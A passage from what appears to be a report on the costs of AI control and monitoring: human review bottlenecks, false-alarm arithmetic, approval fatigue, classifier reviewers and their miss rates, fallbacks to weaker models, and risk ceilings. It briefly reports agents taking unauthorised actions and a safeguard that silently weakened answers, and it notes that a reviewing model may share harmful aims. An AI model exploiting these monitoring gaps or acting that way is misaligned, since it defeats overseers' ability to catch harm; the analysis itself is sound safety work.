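The discounts for slower service are also a poor guide to the cost of delaying an agent, because the wait applies to each request, not to the whole job. An agent that makes 200 requests in a row, each depending on the last, waits 200 times. Google recommends Flex for sequential workflows, but at its target of 1 to 15 minutes a request, those requests would take between 3 hours 20 minutes and 50 hours. A developer who wanted the work the same day would be unlikely to accept that, even at half price.

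List prices depend on what speed costs the seller as well as what it is worth to the buyer. Anthropic's price for the same advertised speed-up fell from six times the standard price to twice the standard price within a few models, and it seems unlikely that customers' time lost most of its value in that period. At the earlier price, the delays in the example would cost about $92 instead of $18. OpenAI will double the price of Ultrafast on March 1, 2027, though customers will presumably value speed no more than they did the day before. Price lists also don't show how many people buy each service. If only a few do, the price indicates something about how much they value speed, but little about how much everyone else does.

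OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* promises more consistent speeds as well as faster ones, and guarantees enterprise customers a minimum number of tokens per second, so part of the premium pays for predictability. Checks make waiting times less predictable, because most steps pass in seconds but a few wait for a person. The price of steady extra speed may therefore understate how much customers dislike occasional long delays.

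The sellers do not recommend paying for speed on the kind of work that control mostly covers. Anthropic's *Fast mode* recommends it for interactive work such as live debugging, and standard speed for long autonomous tasks. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* says that large background jobs often do not need the extra performance, and Google's *New ways to balance cost and reliability in the Gemini API* suggests the cheap, slow Flex tier for agents that browse or think in the background. If an agent works alone for hours with nobody waiting, a few hundred seconds of automatic checks probably cost closer to the patient customer's rate than to the hurried one's. The cost of delay is harder to estimate for developers' own research, because they do not pay list prices for their own models, and delaying an experiment that decides what the company trains next may cost far more than any customer would pay to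 avoid a delay.

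## What human review costs and where it runs out

A check that waits for a person works only if a suitable person is free. A developer can rent more computing for its monitors, but to get more reviewers it has to hire people who understand the work, and each of them adds only about eight hours a day. Extra hardware makes the shortage worse, because the developer can use it to run more agents, which produce more work to review.

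Long tasks also make review slower. A reviewer can judge a single command in seconds, but to judge a day of an agent's research they have to work out what the agent was trying to do, read its code and perhaps rerun part of it. Few people in a company can do that, and most of them have their own research.

### More agents than readers

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that in mid-August agents in the company's research organisation ran for 3.1 workdays, of eight hours each, for every workday its people worked. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours than people worked. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August, according to figures it released in September, reported in The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. *How employment is changing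 at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), published in October, reports that by August interactive agents ran for six hours for every hour employees worked. The two companies' ratios are not directly comparable, since OpenAI's covers only its research organisation and Anthropic's covers only interactive agents.

If people read agents' work ten times as fast as the agents produce it, reading everything would take 31% of staff time at OpenAI's ratio and 60% at Anthropic's. At a ratio of ten to one, it would take all of their time. The assumed reading speed is a guess, but Wilmers and colleagues similarly found that even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents write. They conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports from the same study that agents spend 80% of session time waiting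 for a person to reply. Most of that waiting probably has nothing to do with safety, but it shows that the agents could do far more work than people can currently direct.

Safety review also competes for the attention that people already give agents to make them useful. At OpenAI, over half of agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become Anthropic's bottleneck by June. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the part of a process that nobody speeds up limits the speed of the whole. If writing code takes 80% of the time and reviewing it takes 20%, even instant writing makes the whole process only five times faster.

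### Five thousand alarms for nine harmful actions

In practice, people read only what an automatic check flags. Even that can be far too much when harmful actions are rare. Suppose agents take one million actions a day, ten of them harmful, and a check catches 90% of the harmful ones with a false alarm rate of 0.5%. Each alarm takes a person five minutes to review. (These numbers are invented.)

true alarms = 10 × 0.90 = 9

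false alarms = 999,990 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000

review time = 5,009 × 5 minutes ≈ 417 hours a day

Reviewing the alarms is a full day's work for 52 people. At $100 an hour, it costs about $41,700 a day, or four cents for every action the agents take and $4,600 for every harmful action the check catches. Only one alarm in 557 is real. Reviewers average 96 alarms a day, so each sees a real one about every six working days.

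The bill depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate:

| False alarm rate | False alarms a day | Hours of review | Reviewers | Alarms for each real one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 20,000 | 1,667 | 208 | 2,223 |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 417 | 52 | 557 |
| 0.25% | 2,500 | 209 | 26 | 279 |
| 0.05% | 500 | 42 | 5 | 57 |

Halving the false-alarm rate from 0.5% to 0.25% means the developer needs 26 fewer reviewers and saves about $20,800 a day. Catching all ten harmful actions instead of nine would add only five minutes of review. But the easiest way to reduce false alarms is to make the check less sensitive, which also makes it miss more harmful actions. If the less sensitive check caught eight harmful actions instead of nine, the developer would save about $20,800 a day but let one more harmful action through. The saving would be well worth it if that action deleted a test file, but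 nowhere near worth it if the action leaked the model.

Anything complicated is likely to take longer than five minutes to review. If every alarm took the 30 minutes that OpenAI allows for its most serious alerts, the example would need 313 reviewers.

A second, more careful automatic check can greatly reduce false alarms. Anthropic built one for auto mode, a feature of its coding agent Claude Code in which a classifier approves or blocks actions instead of the user. According to gu-log (2026), a blog that summarised Anthropic's results, the first stage had a false alarm rate of 8.5% on 10,000 real actions, and the full check had a rate of 0.4%. At a million actions a day and five minutes per alarm, reviewing the false alarms would take about 885 people with the first stage alone and about 42 with the full check.

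The scale is larger still at Anthropic, which screened more than a billion decisions by its agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000, according to The Business Times. That is some 21,000 blocks in the month, or nearly 700 a day. At five minutes per block, seven people could review them all, so Anthropic could plausibly have a person look at every one. A false alarm rate of 0.4% on the same traffic would have produced four million alarms and required more than 1,300 reviewers every day, at a company that Inc. Russia says employs just over 3,500 people. Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* says that Anthropic's monitoring flags suspicious activity for human review, but not how much. A low block rate is reassuring only if the check misses little, and neither Yeni Şafak nor The Business Times gives a miss rate.

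### What an audit budget leaves unread

Most developers would start from the number of reviewers they have, which sets the audit budget (the amount of work that people can inspect in a given period). Ten reviewers can read 960 of the 5,009 alarms in the example. If they choose at random, they will on average see fewer than two of the nine real ones. The other seven or so will go unread, and the tenth harmful action never raised an alarm.

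Ranking the alarms by how suspicious they look should do much better. If the top 960 included seven of the nine, the developer would get most of the benefit with ten reviewers instead of 52. It would still have to decide whether to allow the actions behind the other 4,049 alarms, block them all, or hold them until someone has time to review them. Allowing them would mean ignoring warnings from its own check.

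The budget also has to cover some actions that the check did not flag, since otherwise nobody learns what it misses. Random inspection finds rare harm very slowly. If the ten reviewers spent a tenth of their time on unflagged actions, they would read 96 out of about 995,000 each day. If one of those 995,000 were harmful each day, the reviewers would expect to find one about every 28 years.

Random audits can still put an upper bound on how common a problem is. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, advises anyone who wants to skip review to collect about 3/q clean audits first, where q is the error rate below which skipping is acceptable. If the true error rate were q, that many audits would all come back clean only about 5% of the time. An error rate of 1% requires 300 clean audits, which take 25 hours at five minutes each. The example's rate of one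 harmful action in 100,000 requires 300,000 clean audits, or 25,000 hours, which would occupy the team of ten for over 300 days. Even then, the result holds only if the reviewers recognise harm when they see it and the agents' later work resembles the work they audited.

The Next Web describes a real search of this kind by Anthropic in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, just under 2% of the total. One person spending five minutes on each would have needed about 400 working years to read them. Anthropic instead used its own models and tools for inspecting models' internal workings, and still took until August to find an incident from January.

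### Why a fully busy reviewer is expensive

An audit budget that just covers the average number of alarms is too small, because alarms do not arrive evenly. Take one specialist who needs five minutes for an average alarm. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, where alarms arrive at random and review times vary, the average wait before the review begins is:

wait = review time × u ÷ (1 − u)

Here u is the share of the specialist's time that reviews take up.

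| Share of time in use | Average wait |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 5 minutes |
| 80% | 20 minutes |
| 90% | 45 minutes |
| 95% | 1 hour 35 minutes |
| 99% | 8 hours 15 minutes |

A reviewer who is busy half the day can quickly clear a sudden cluster of alarms. One who is busy 95% of the time has little time to catch up, so a morning backlog can last all day, and at 100% the queue grows without limit.

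Keeping a reviewer fully busy therefore looks cheap only if nobody counts the delay. A specialist who is busy 90% of the time handles 10.8 alarms an hour, and each alarm waits an average of 45 minutes. If delay costs 50 cents a minute, the rate a hurried customer pays for speed, the queue costs $243 an hour. A second specialist at $100 an hour would cut the average wait to just over a minute and the cost of delay to about $7 an hour, even though both specialists would be idle more than half the time. If delay costs 2.5 cents a minute, the patient customer's rate, the original queue costs only $12 an hour, and a second specialist would cost more than they save.

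Large teams suffer less from this. The 5,009 daily alarms in the example, spread over 24 hours, would keep about 17.4 people busy on average. The same kind of model gives an average wait of about seven minutes with 18 people on duty and under a minute with 20. These figures assume that any reviewer can handle any alarm and that alarms arrive independently, and neither is likely. One faulty software update could set off hundreds of alarms at once, and a reviewer who knows the training code may be unable to assess an alarm about network security. A developer probably has several small queues, some with only one or two qualified reviewers.

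Work can also wait for human review much longer than in these calculations. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks after its models took unauthorised actions, and some were still paused on September 1, pending manual review by staff or updates to the monitoring tools, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

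### A company that doubled its output

The best evidence of what happens when review capacity lags behind comes from ordinary software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. (A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged.) The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, with colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months as a comparison group to account for company-wide trends.

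Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Not all of the rise came from AI, and the researchers' main estimate of the increase within individual developers is 1.46 times. They are surer of its direction than its size, because developers chose when to start using AI tools and how much to use them.

The company's pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, while approvals without any comment roughly doubled. Across the company, the share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

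Careful review also became slower. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of the pull requests that received it took at least 63 hours from first commit to completion. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered, but mainly because more code skipped careful human review. Tech Trenches' *If AI Writes It and Nobody Reads It, What's Your Job?* cites a larger dataset from LinearB, an engineering analytics vendor, that also shows delays. Across 8.1 million pull requests, the 75th-percentile wait for someone to pick one up was 17.6 hours for agent-written requests and 3.4 hours for unassisted ones. Part of the gap may come from reviewers leaving the less promising work until last.

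He and colleagues show that a company under pressure to produce more let human review get thinner, even though it had generous AI budgets and could have set targets for review too. They do not show how much review its people could have done, because the company never tried to keep coverage constant. The thinner review did no obvious damage. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and AI-written changes did not lead to disproportionately more bug fixes. But these measures pick up ordinary mistakes that someone notices within weeks. The reviewers were also looking for bugs, whereas control needs them to look for deliberate harm. A few well-hidden harmful changes among the 196,212 would not have shown up in any of these figures.

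### Approval fatigue

Reviewers can also lose focus before they run out of time. After enough requests, people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving", which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* discusses figures showing that users approved 93% of Claude Code's requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%.

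A high approval rate proves little by itself, since even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly every request if nearly all of them were harmless. Anthropic has better evidence from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's coding session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous command came early in a session, but about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

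Anthropic ran this study on its own product and used it to promote an automated alternative. The testers also had less to lose than real users, because they were not working on their own code. Both are reasons to doubt the exact figures, but they don't explain the decline within sessions as easily, because those conditions were the same at the beginning and the end. The 52 reviewers in the example might decline in the same way, and each would pass the fiftieth alarm after about four hours, with nearly half the day's alarms still to come. At the testers' average rate, the reviewers would stop about one of the nine harmful actions that the check correctly flagged. Trained reviewers who spend five minutes on each alarm should do much better than people clicking through prompts, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

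Some of what looks like fatigue may be a sensible change of method. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that human interventions per internal session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. According to CFA UK's summary of the study, experienced users let the agent run without approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but also interrupted it more often. They had apparently switched from approving every step to watching for trouble. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of individual requests. A developer with few reviewers would probably do better to give them fewer, larger decisions.

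### Handing the review to AI

Anthropic responded by having a classifier, instead of users, approve most actions. From August 14, 2026, it made this auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and its performance did not decline as sessions got longer. It uses extra computing on each action, which Anthropic now pays for instead of charging those subscribers.

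The saving can be large. Suppose an AI reviewer investigates each of the 5,009 alarms for 50 cents, dismisses 95% of the false ones and passes the rest to people. The investigations cost about $2,500 a day. People then read 259 alarms, which takes three reviewers instead of 52 and costs about $2,200. The total is about $4,700 a day instead of $41,700. This assumes that the AI reviewer dismisses none of the nine real alarms.

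The reviewing model will probably dismiss some real alarms. Resilient Cyber reports that auto mode missed 17% of real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, though the set had only 52 examples, according to gu-log. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Most of these tests also concern an agent that is careless or too eager. If the working model may have harmful aims, a copy of it may share them, so the reviewer has to be a trusted model. Trusted models are usually weaker, and a weaker reviewer will either dismiss more real alarms or send more false ones to people.

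Measuring the AI reviewer's accuracy also takes human labour. By the 3/q rule, showing that it dismisses no more than 1% of real alarms requires about 300 real alarms with none wrongly dismissed. At nine real alarms a day, that takes 33 days, during which people must spend about 13,900 hours reading every alarm to find out which are real. Planting test cases is quicker because the developer already knows the answers, but *Counting the Bandages* cites research showing that planted errors can make detection look better than it is. The paper also derives that reviewers who overrate the source of a piece of work check it less and let more errors through. This could easily happen to people who read only what an AI reviewer has already examined.

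After such a trial, people would still have to sample the alarms that the AI reviewer dismisses, in case its performance changes. Reading 1% of them takes about four hours a day. If the reviewer wrongly dismisses one harmful action a day, the sample will include one of these mistakes about every 100 days.

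## What users lose when work is blocked, redone or handed to a weaker model

After an alarm, the system can block the flagged work, have the same model redo it, or hand it to a weaker model that the developer trusts. Because most alarms are false, these responses mainly affect legitimate users.

Usefulness is the value of the legitimate work a system does with checks in place, divided by the value of the legitimate work it would do without them. Refusing to help a thief doesn't lower usefulness, because that work isn't legitimate. If a system does $100 worth of legitimate work a day without checks and $90 worth with them, its usefulness is 90%.

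Value is hard to observe, so researchers usually count successful tasks, but this count can be misleading. Suppose a model can complete 100 tasks, 99 of them worth $1 each and one worth $100. If a check blocks only the $100 task, the success rate is still 99%, but usefulness is just under 50%. Success rates also treat a wrong answer and no answer as equally bad. If a right answer is worth $10 and a wrong one costs $10 to find and repair, a model that is right half the time is worth nothing on average, and users would do as well if it refused to answer.

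### Sending a tenth of the work elsewhere

Suppose a strong model succeeds on 80% of tasks and a weak one on 50%, and a check flags 10 harmless tasks in every 100. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If the weak model takes over the flagged tasks:

0.90 × 80% + 0.10 × 50% = 77%

| Response to the flagged tasks | Successes per 100 tasks | Usefulness, by success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
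| No checks | 80 | 100% |
| The strong model tries again | 80 | 100% |
| The weak model takes over | 77 | 96% |
| The system refuses | 72 | 90% |

The table shows no loss from redoing the work because it leaves out the extra computing and delay and assumes the new attempt passes the check. But a task flagged once is more likely than most to be flagged again. If it is, the system has to refuse it or hand it to a weaker model.

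The 77% figure also depends on flagged tasks being typical. The loss is the share of tasks handed over times the difference between the two models' success rates on those tasks. If the strong model succeeds on 70% of the hardest tenth and the weak one on only 10%, handing over that tenth lowers overall success by 6 points instead of 3, to 74%. Handing over tasks makes almost no difference when both models can do them, or when even the strong model nearly always fails. The largest losses come from tasks that only the strong model can do, which are also the reason for using it.

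A check may well flag those tasks more often than others, because long tasks give it more chances to raise a false alarm. If each step has a 0.1% chance of raising one, a 200-step task has an 18% chance of at least one. The material an agent collects can also set off a check. Anthropic tells users of its Opus 5 and 5.5 models that its classifiers review everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user didn't type can trigger a switch to another model.

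### One model, with and without a fallback

In June 2026, Anthropic released the same model as Claude Fable 5 for the general public and as Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of vetted partners. When Fable's classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answered instead. These safeguards are aimed at users rather than at the model, but users lose the same kind of value when a control protocol hands flagged work to a weaker model.

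Because the two versions share the same underlying model, the difference between their scores comes from the safeguards, apart from chance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives both versions' scores on four tests of coding and computer use:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5, with fallback | Opus 4.8 alone | Fable 5 ÷ Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | 95% | 88.6% | 99% |
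| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% | 99.6% |
| OSWorld-Verified | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% | 100% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% | 96% |

The safeguards made almost no difference on three of the tests, but the score fell more on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. There, 20.9% of Fable's attempts set off a safeguard, and Opus 4.8 finished them. If those attempts had been typical, the score should have fallen by about 1.1 points, to 86.9%, but it fell by 3.7 points. The Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 scores rest on 445 attempts each, so chance may explain part of the difference. The larger drop would also fit if Opus is unusually weak on the flagged tasks, or if taking over a half-finished job is harder than starting it.

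The fallback removes 3.7 of the 5.3 points by which Mythos 5 beats Opus 4.8, or 70% of its advantage. A customer who could use Opus 4.8 anyway is paying for that advantage, so to them the loss is large even though usefulness is still 96%.

Users lose more when no fallback is set up. Anthropic's own apps switch to Opus automatically, but software that calls Fable directly gets a refusal unless the customer has arranged for another model to take over. If every flagged attempt at Terminal-Bench had failed, Fable could have scored at most 79.1%, less than Opus 4.8 alone. Published scores therefore mean little unless testers say which fallback they used, if any. Evaluation software from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lets testers name up to three fallback models, which it tries in order whenever a safety classifier declines a request.

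The independent testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 with the fallback and gave it a score of 60 on its general index, compared with 56 for Opus 4.8. It doesn't give a score without safeguards, so usefulness can't be calculated from these figures, but they show that customers still got a better model than Opus 4.8, at a higher price. In July, Artificial Analysis put the average cost of an index task at $2.75 for Fable 5 with fallback and $1.80 for Opus 4.8. By then Anthropic had released Opus 5, at $2.03 a task. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Opus 5 scored 61 and did not hand biology questions to another model, so many customers could get slightly better results than with Fable 5, for less money and with fewer interruptions.

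### Who bears the false alarms

At launch, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. It had tuned the safeguards cautiously to release the model sooner, and it acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

A 5% fallback rate could mean that every user meets a fallback in one session out of 20, or that one user in 20 meets one in every session. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked, so the second case was probably closer to the truth. The block affected people asking about their lab results as well as professional researchers. The loss was considerable for the researchers, since Anthropic's own scientists had preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus models about 80% of the time in blind comparisons.

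In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier on more detailed rules and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its own tests. If the requests it newly lets through are all harmless, at least 85% of the earlier fallbacks were false alarms. Anthropic says that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months, so users in other fields got the model earlier while biologists put up with more fallbacks. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives the same 85% figure for medical and biology questions in Fable 5.1, the September update, and says that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

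Refusal rates can be close to zero even when fallbacks are common. Anthropic tested its models in 16 policy areas and seven languages, using prompts about sensitive subjects that a model ought to answer. Fable 5 refused 0.01% of the prompts when called directly and 0.49% under the instructions it gets in the Claude app. Opus 4.8, the weaker model it falls back to, refused 0.35% and 0.49%. Anthropic ran Fable with its fallback switched on, so a prompt that Opus answered instead presumably did not count as refused. Nearly every prompt got an answer, but the test doesn't show how often that answer came from Opus.

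Users can also lose quality without knowing it. Fable 5 originally had a safeguard that weakened its answers, without notifying the user, to avoid helping other companies build frontier models. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026), and critics objected that a tool should either do what people ask or tell them that it won't. Within days, Anthropic replaced the safeguard with an ordinary fallback to an Opus model. The critics' objection was sound on practical as well as moral grounds, because users who aren't told that an answer has been weakened may rely on it instead of checking it or trying another model. Since users couldn't tell which answers were affected, they also had reason to doubt far more than 0.03% of them.

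### Permissions that only some users get

Some restrictions apply before any work begins. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests. Anthropic's cyber safeguards are nearly as strict. On a test of building attacks on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Fable's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 reached 78% of the test's milestones and Opus 4.8 reached 40%, so a user whose work falls back to Opus gets about half as far.

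The safeguard is meant to keep these abilities from criminals, but a security team that wants to know how dangerous a flaw is before a criminal exploits it loses something valuable without them. Vetting lets a developer treat the two differently. Anthropic gives Mythos 5 to selected defenders of important software and plans similar access for some biologists. The loss then falls on legitimate users who have not been vetted, such as a small security firm unknown to Anthropic.

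A developer using AI control withholds permissions from the agent. For example, the developer might let the agent write a change to a live system but not install it. A person then has to install the change, but the agent would score just as well on a coding test that ends when the code is written. A test measures the effect of a missing permission only if its tasks need that permission.

### Work that nobody sends

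People stop using a model for work they expect it to refuse. Anthropic tells users in its help pages to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity, and it does not recommend Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology research. A biologist who follows this advice never triggers a classifier, so fallback statistics don't include the lost work.

When users give up because of fallbacks, the fallback rate can improve. Suppose 50 of 1,000 sessions involve a fallback and 40 of those are biologists' sessions. If the biologists give up, 10 of the remaining 960 sessions involve a fallback, and the rate falls from 5% to about 1% although the safeguards are just as strict. Something like this may already be happening. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

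Other safety measures can have the same effect. Anthropic stores all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days to help it detect attacks and reduce false alarms. A business that has promised clients that no other company will keep their data may have to use a different model, even if the classifiers would rarely have interfered with its work.

Staff at an AI company who know that an agent can't touch a certain system will do work on that system by hand or leave it undone. The company's logs don't show what staff would have delegated, but the company could ask them what they would delegate if the restriction were gone, though their answers would be rough.

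### Ability lost in safety training

Checks don't change the model, so a developer can recover the lost usefulness by switching them off. Any ability lost through safety training stays lost until the developer retrains the model. Leike's performance tax covers both kinds of loss, but most of the early measurements are of losses from training.

Those measurements are now mainly of historical interest. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* reports that the first version of InstructGPT got worse at some standard tests of question answering and translation, and that OpenAI largely fixed this by mixing some of the original training text back in. Other developers sometimes found that alignment training raised scores. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) summarises later studies. In 2024, researchers found that averaging models gave the best balance between alignment and ability, and a 2025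 study found that reasoning suffered more than other abilities. These results came from particular models, training methods and tests, so they are weak evidence of how much safety training reduces a model's abilities in late 2026.

Young's complaint is that researchers use the term to mean that "some capability was lost" and measure it as a difference in test scores before and after training, without a mathematical definition. The paper proposes one. A model represents text as long lists of numbers, which can be treated as points in a space with many dimensions. Young assumes that moving in one direction in this space makes the model safer and that moving in other directions makes it better at particular tasks. For a single ability, the tax rate is the squared cosine of the angle between its direction and the safety direction:

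tax rate = cos²(angle)

When the directions for safety and the ability are 90 degrees apart, the rate is zero, and training can make the model safer without affecting the ability. At 60 degrees the rate is 25%, and training that leaves the ability unchanged can still achieve √(1 − 0.25), or about 87%, of the safety gain possible if the ability didn't matter. At zero degrees the two directions coincide, so neither safety nor the ability can change without the other.

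The definition leads to a testable prediction. Part of the tax should come from directions that overlap only because the model has too little room to keep them apart. This part should shrink in larger models, provided that the number of abilities grows more slowly than the room for them. The rest comes from the structure of the data and should remain at any size. Young suggests plotting the tax on each task against model size to distinguish the two parts.

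All of this assumes that safety and ability correspond to straight directions, which is a strong simplification. Young does not count the earlier findings as evidence for the theory, because many other theories would fit them equally well. Even if the theory is right, a tax rate of 25% does not mean that users lose a quarter of the model's value or that the developer needs a quarter more computing. Like the narrower definitions before it, this one leaves out checks, so Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have the same tax rate even though a biologist could do professional research with only one of them.

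## How safety gained is weighed against usefulness lost

A check that reduces a system's value to users by 5% may be worthwhile or wasteful, depending on how much risk it removes. A developer therefore needs a rule for weighing lost usefulness against the chance of serious harm.

### A ceiling on serious harm

The usual way to state the problem is to maximise value subject to a limit on risk. Call each choice of models, tasks and checks an arrangement. Among the arrangements for which

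probability of serious harm ≤ ceiling

the developer picks the one with the highest value of

usefulness − cost

Both are in the same unit, and cost covers computing, delay and reviewers' time.

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose almost the same rule for deployed language models in general. From the value of completed requests they subtract the cost of running the model, retries, human review, and any failures that have a defensible price, such as a refund issued by mistake. People can rank other failures, such as severe clinical errors, by how bad they are, but cannot agree on a price. Adding a severity score to an amount of money would give a number with no meaningful unit, so they leave these failures out of the calculation. Instead, they cap the probability of each one and reject any system that exceeds a cap, however valuable it is.

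They subtract costs instead of dividing by them because a ratio favours cheap systems that do very little. In their example, a completed request is worth $1. A cheap system completes 20% of requests at 1 cent per request, and a better one completes 90% at 10 cents. Dividing value by cost gives 20 for the cheap system and 9 for the better one, but subtracting cost from value gives 19 cents per request for the cheap system and 80 cents for the better one. Ranking checks by risk removed per dollar has the same flaw, since a nearly free check can rank first even if it removes almost no risk.

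Ceilings have a weakness too. Once a system is below its ceiling, the developer gets no credit for making it safer, and may skip a check that would remove most of the remaining risk at almost no cost. Any ceiling that restricts the developer also still puts a weight on harm, equal to the usefulness the developer would gain if the ceiling were slightly higher. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this weight to decide which answers a system should show. The system shows an answer if its value is at least the weight times the amount by which the answer's risk exceeds the ceiling.

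Somebody also has to choose the risk ceiling. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, as an example, that each frontier company should create less than a 1% existential risk per month, as judged by outside assessors. It acknowledges that this is "enormously high" compared with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. An aircraft flying nonstop for a month at that limit would have roughly one fourteen-thousandth of the 1% risk. The proposal defends its figure by arguing that even 1% may be extremely hard to achieve while AI is changing so fast.

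### Four arrangements and the price of safety

Suppose a developer can choose among four arrangements, described here with invented numbers. Usefulness is measured after subtracting running costs, and each point is worth $1 million a year. Risk is the probability of one serious harm during the year. The last three columns show usefulness minus the expected cost of that harm, for three guesses at how much damage it would do.

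| Arrangement | Usefulness | Risk | Net value if the harm costs $100 million | If it costs $1 billion | If it costs $10 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong model, no checks | 100 | 2.0% | 98 | 80 | −100 |
| Strong model, light checks | 95 | 0.6% | 94.4 | 89 | 35 |
| Strong model, heavy checks | 80 | 0.4% | 79.6 | 76 | 40 |
| Weak model only | 60 | 0.1% | 59.9 | 59 | 50 |

Light checks reduce usefulness by 5 points and risk by 1.4 percentage points, a loss of 3.6 points of usefulness for each percentage point of risk removed. Moving from light to heavy checks reduces usefulness by another 15 points but risk by only 0.2 percentage points, a loss of 75 points of usefulness per percentage point. A developer could accept light checks and refuse heavy ones without being careless about safety.

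Light checks are worth having if the harm would cost more than about $357 million ($5 million ÷ 0.014). Replacing the checked strong model with the weak one costs $35 million and lowers the risk by half a percentage point, so it is worthwhile only if the harm would cost more than $7 billion. A company that counts only its own losses will put a lower figure on the harm than one that also counts losses to outsiders, so it may stop at an earlier step.

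Heavy checks are not the best choice in any column, and no other estimate of the damage would make them so. Even at $7 billion, where light checks and the weak model tie at $53 million, heavy checks come to $52 million. A developer who faces a ceiling of 0.4% can also do better. Sending 60% of tasks to the strong model with light checks and 40% to the weak model gives:

usefulness = 0.60 × 95 + 0.40 × 60 = 81

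risk = 0.60 × 0.6% + 0.40 × 0.1% = 0.4%

This mixture of light checks and the weak model is one point more useful than heavy checks, at the same risk. Going from light to heavy checks loses 75 points of usefulness for each percentage point of risk removed, but going from heavy checks to the weak model loses only 67. When the second step loses less usefulness per point of risk than the first, a mixture of the arrangements on either side beats the one in the middle.

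The arrangements that remain form the efficient frontier, along which less risk always means less usefulness. Its slope is the amount of usefulness lost for each unit of risk removed. The method comes from older work on choosing between prediction models. *A graphical analysis of cost-sensitive regression problems* (2012) shows that using a biased coin to choose between two models gives, on average, any result on the straight line between them, so a model that falls below the line can be discarded. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* uses the same idea to find which models could be best under some combination of costs, before the costs are known.

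According to *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012), a broad class of repeated decisions has a best plan that mixes at most one more fixed policy than there are constraints. A developer with a single ceiling on risk therefore needs to mix at most two arrangements. The table below gives the best choice at several risk ceilings, and includes the option of leaving some tasks undone, which has no usefulness and no risk.

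| Ceiling | Best arrangement | Usefulness | Usefulness lost if the ceiling falls by 0.01 percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5% | No checks | 100 | 0 |
| 1.0% | Light checks on 71% of tasks, no checks on the rest | 96.4 | 0.04 |
| 0.4% | Light checks on 60%, weak model on the rest | 81 | 0.7 |
| 0.2% | Light checks on 20%, weak model on the rest | 67 | 0.7 |
| 0.05% | Weak model on 50%, no AI on the rest | 30 | 6 |

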